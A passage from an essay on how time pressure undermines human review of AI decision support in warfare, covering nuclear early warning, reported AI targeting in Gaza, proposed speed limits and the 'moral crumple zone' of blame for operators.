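- evaluate the likely effects of acting on it
- filter its information and advice

A person with no discretionary time can't do the first three for the case in front of them, so split-second approval fails this standard even if a human gives it.

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent from induced shortages of time, which correspond closely to event-driven and workload-driven pressure. Their example of an inherent shortage is nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Faster AI would leave leaders more time to think, as some planners hope, only if it saved more time than checking its answer added. Leaders would need to check because one false alarm could start a nuclear war. If AI gave a warning two minutes sooner but checking it took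 four minutes longer, leaders would have two minutes less to think.

AI may still have a role in early warning. Staff might check its output while other officers contact the leaders, or the AI might speed up the older checks. But engineers have to measure the time from launch to a warning that leaders can trust, because a faster first alert may not shorten that time.

Amoroso and colleagues' example of an induced shortage of time is the Israeli military's reported use of AI in Gaza. According to an anonymous source, automation raised the number of targets produced from 50 a year to 100 a day, and superiors judged staff by how many they produced. Amoroso and colleagues recommend slowing down high-stakes decisions, assigning responsibility clearly, and training people to question the advice. Slowing down could work here because commanders set the pace. Training alone would do little for a reviewer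 who has to meet a daily quota.

The standard is more useful for planned strikes than for missile defence. Amoroso and colleagues don't specify how many minutes a considered judgement needs, and no single number would suit every target. An army could still measure how long independent reviewers take to find planted errors and staff its targeting teams to allow that much time.

### Slowing the tempo

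Another response is to treat speed as something that can change. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports on a panel discussion in The Hague in which Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked whether humanitarian law sets a speed limit. The law requires human judgements about who and what an army may attack. If those judgements take time, they may limit how fast the army can lawfully choose targets. Davison also asked whether the speed that gives commanders an advantage helps protect civilians.

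Delay can also lead to deaths. A missile-defence crew who wait for certainty may let a missile hit a town, and soldiers may die while a commander reconsiders an air strike that would save them. The Cipher Brief article adds that an opponent who leaves decisions to machines won't wait for a slower side to finish its review.

These objections are strong for defence against an attack in progress, but much weaker for a planned strike on a building, which planners can examine well before a war. They would have to check again shortly before the strike, since civilians may have moved in. Going slower might still give up some military advantage, but planners would be choosing how much risk to impose on civilians.

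A speed limit for all sides would be fairer, but it would be hard to verify, because outsiders can't easily see how long a reviewer looked at a screen. Amoroso and colleagues would like a treaty on AI in warfare but recognise that one is unlikely soon, so they suggest putting the requirements into national military manuals first. A rule requiring two independent reviews of each fixed target is also easier to audit than a speed limit.

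### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person closest to the failure can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in Elish's comparison, the person who absorbs the blame protects the technology and the company behind it.

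Time pressure makes it more likely that people will be held responsible for something they had little control over. An organisation can put a person at the end of a fast process, give them a stop button, and later point out that they didn't press it. The Lion Air pilots are a clear example. They were in command of the aircraft, but nobody had told them about the software that was pushing its nose down.

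Elish's term only partly fits the Tempe crash. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had more control than the term suggests, because she could have watched the road instead of her phone. But Uber had made the car depend on the attention of one bored person, so her conduct alone doesn't explain the crash. Ramos had even more control, because his men fired when he authorised it. He immediately told his commander that he was responsible.

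Fear of blame can also make people less willing to overrule a machine. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who wrongly overrides the system will be blamed personally, whereas one who accepts bad advice may be able to blame the AI. In Elish's account, the operator may be blamed for accepting the advice too. Still, people who expect more trouble for a wrong override than for a wrong approval have a reason to approve, even when they have doubts and enough time to look into them.

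Santoro proposes spreading accountability along the whole chain, from engineers and buyers to commanders and operators. Each would answer for their own part, with harsher treatment for recklessness than for an honest mistake. This is fairer, but if everyone is partly responsible, each may find it easy to blame the others. Organisations can reduce that risk by naming who approved each threshold, staffing level and time limit.

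The record should also include how long the last reviewer had and what was on the screen. If a competent but slow reviewer couldn't have found the error in that time, the people who designed the process should be held responsible for the missing check. A reviewer who had ten minutes and never opened the file can't use lack of time as an excuse.
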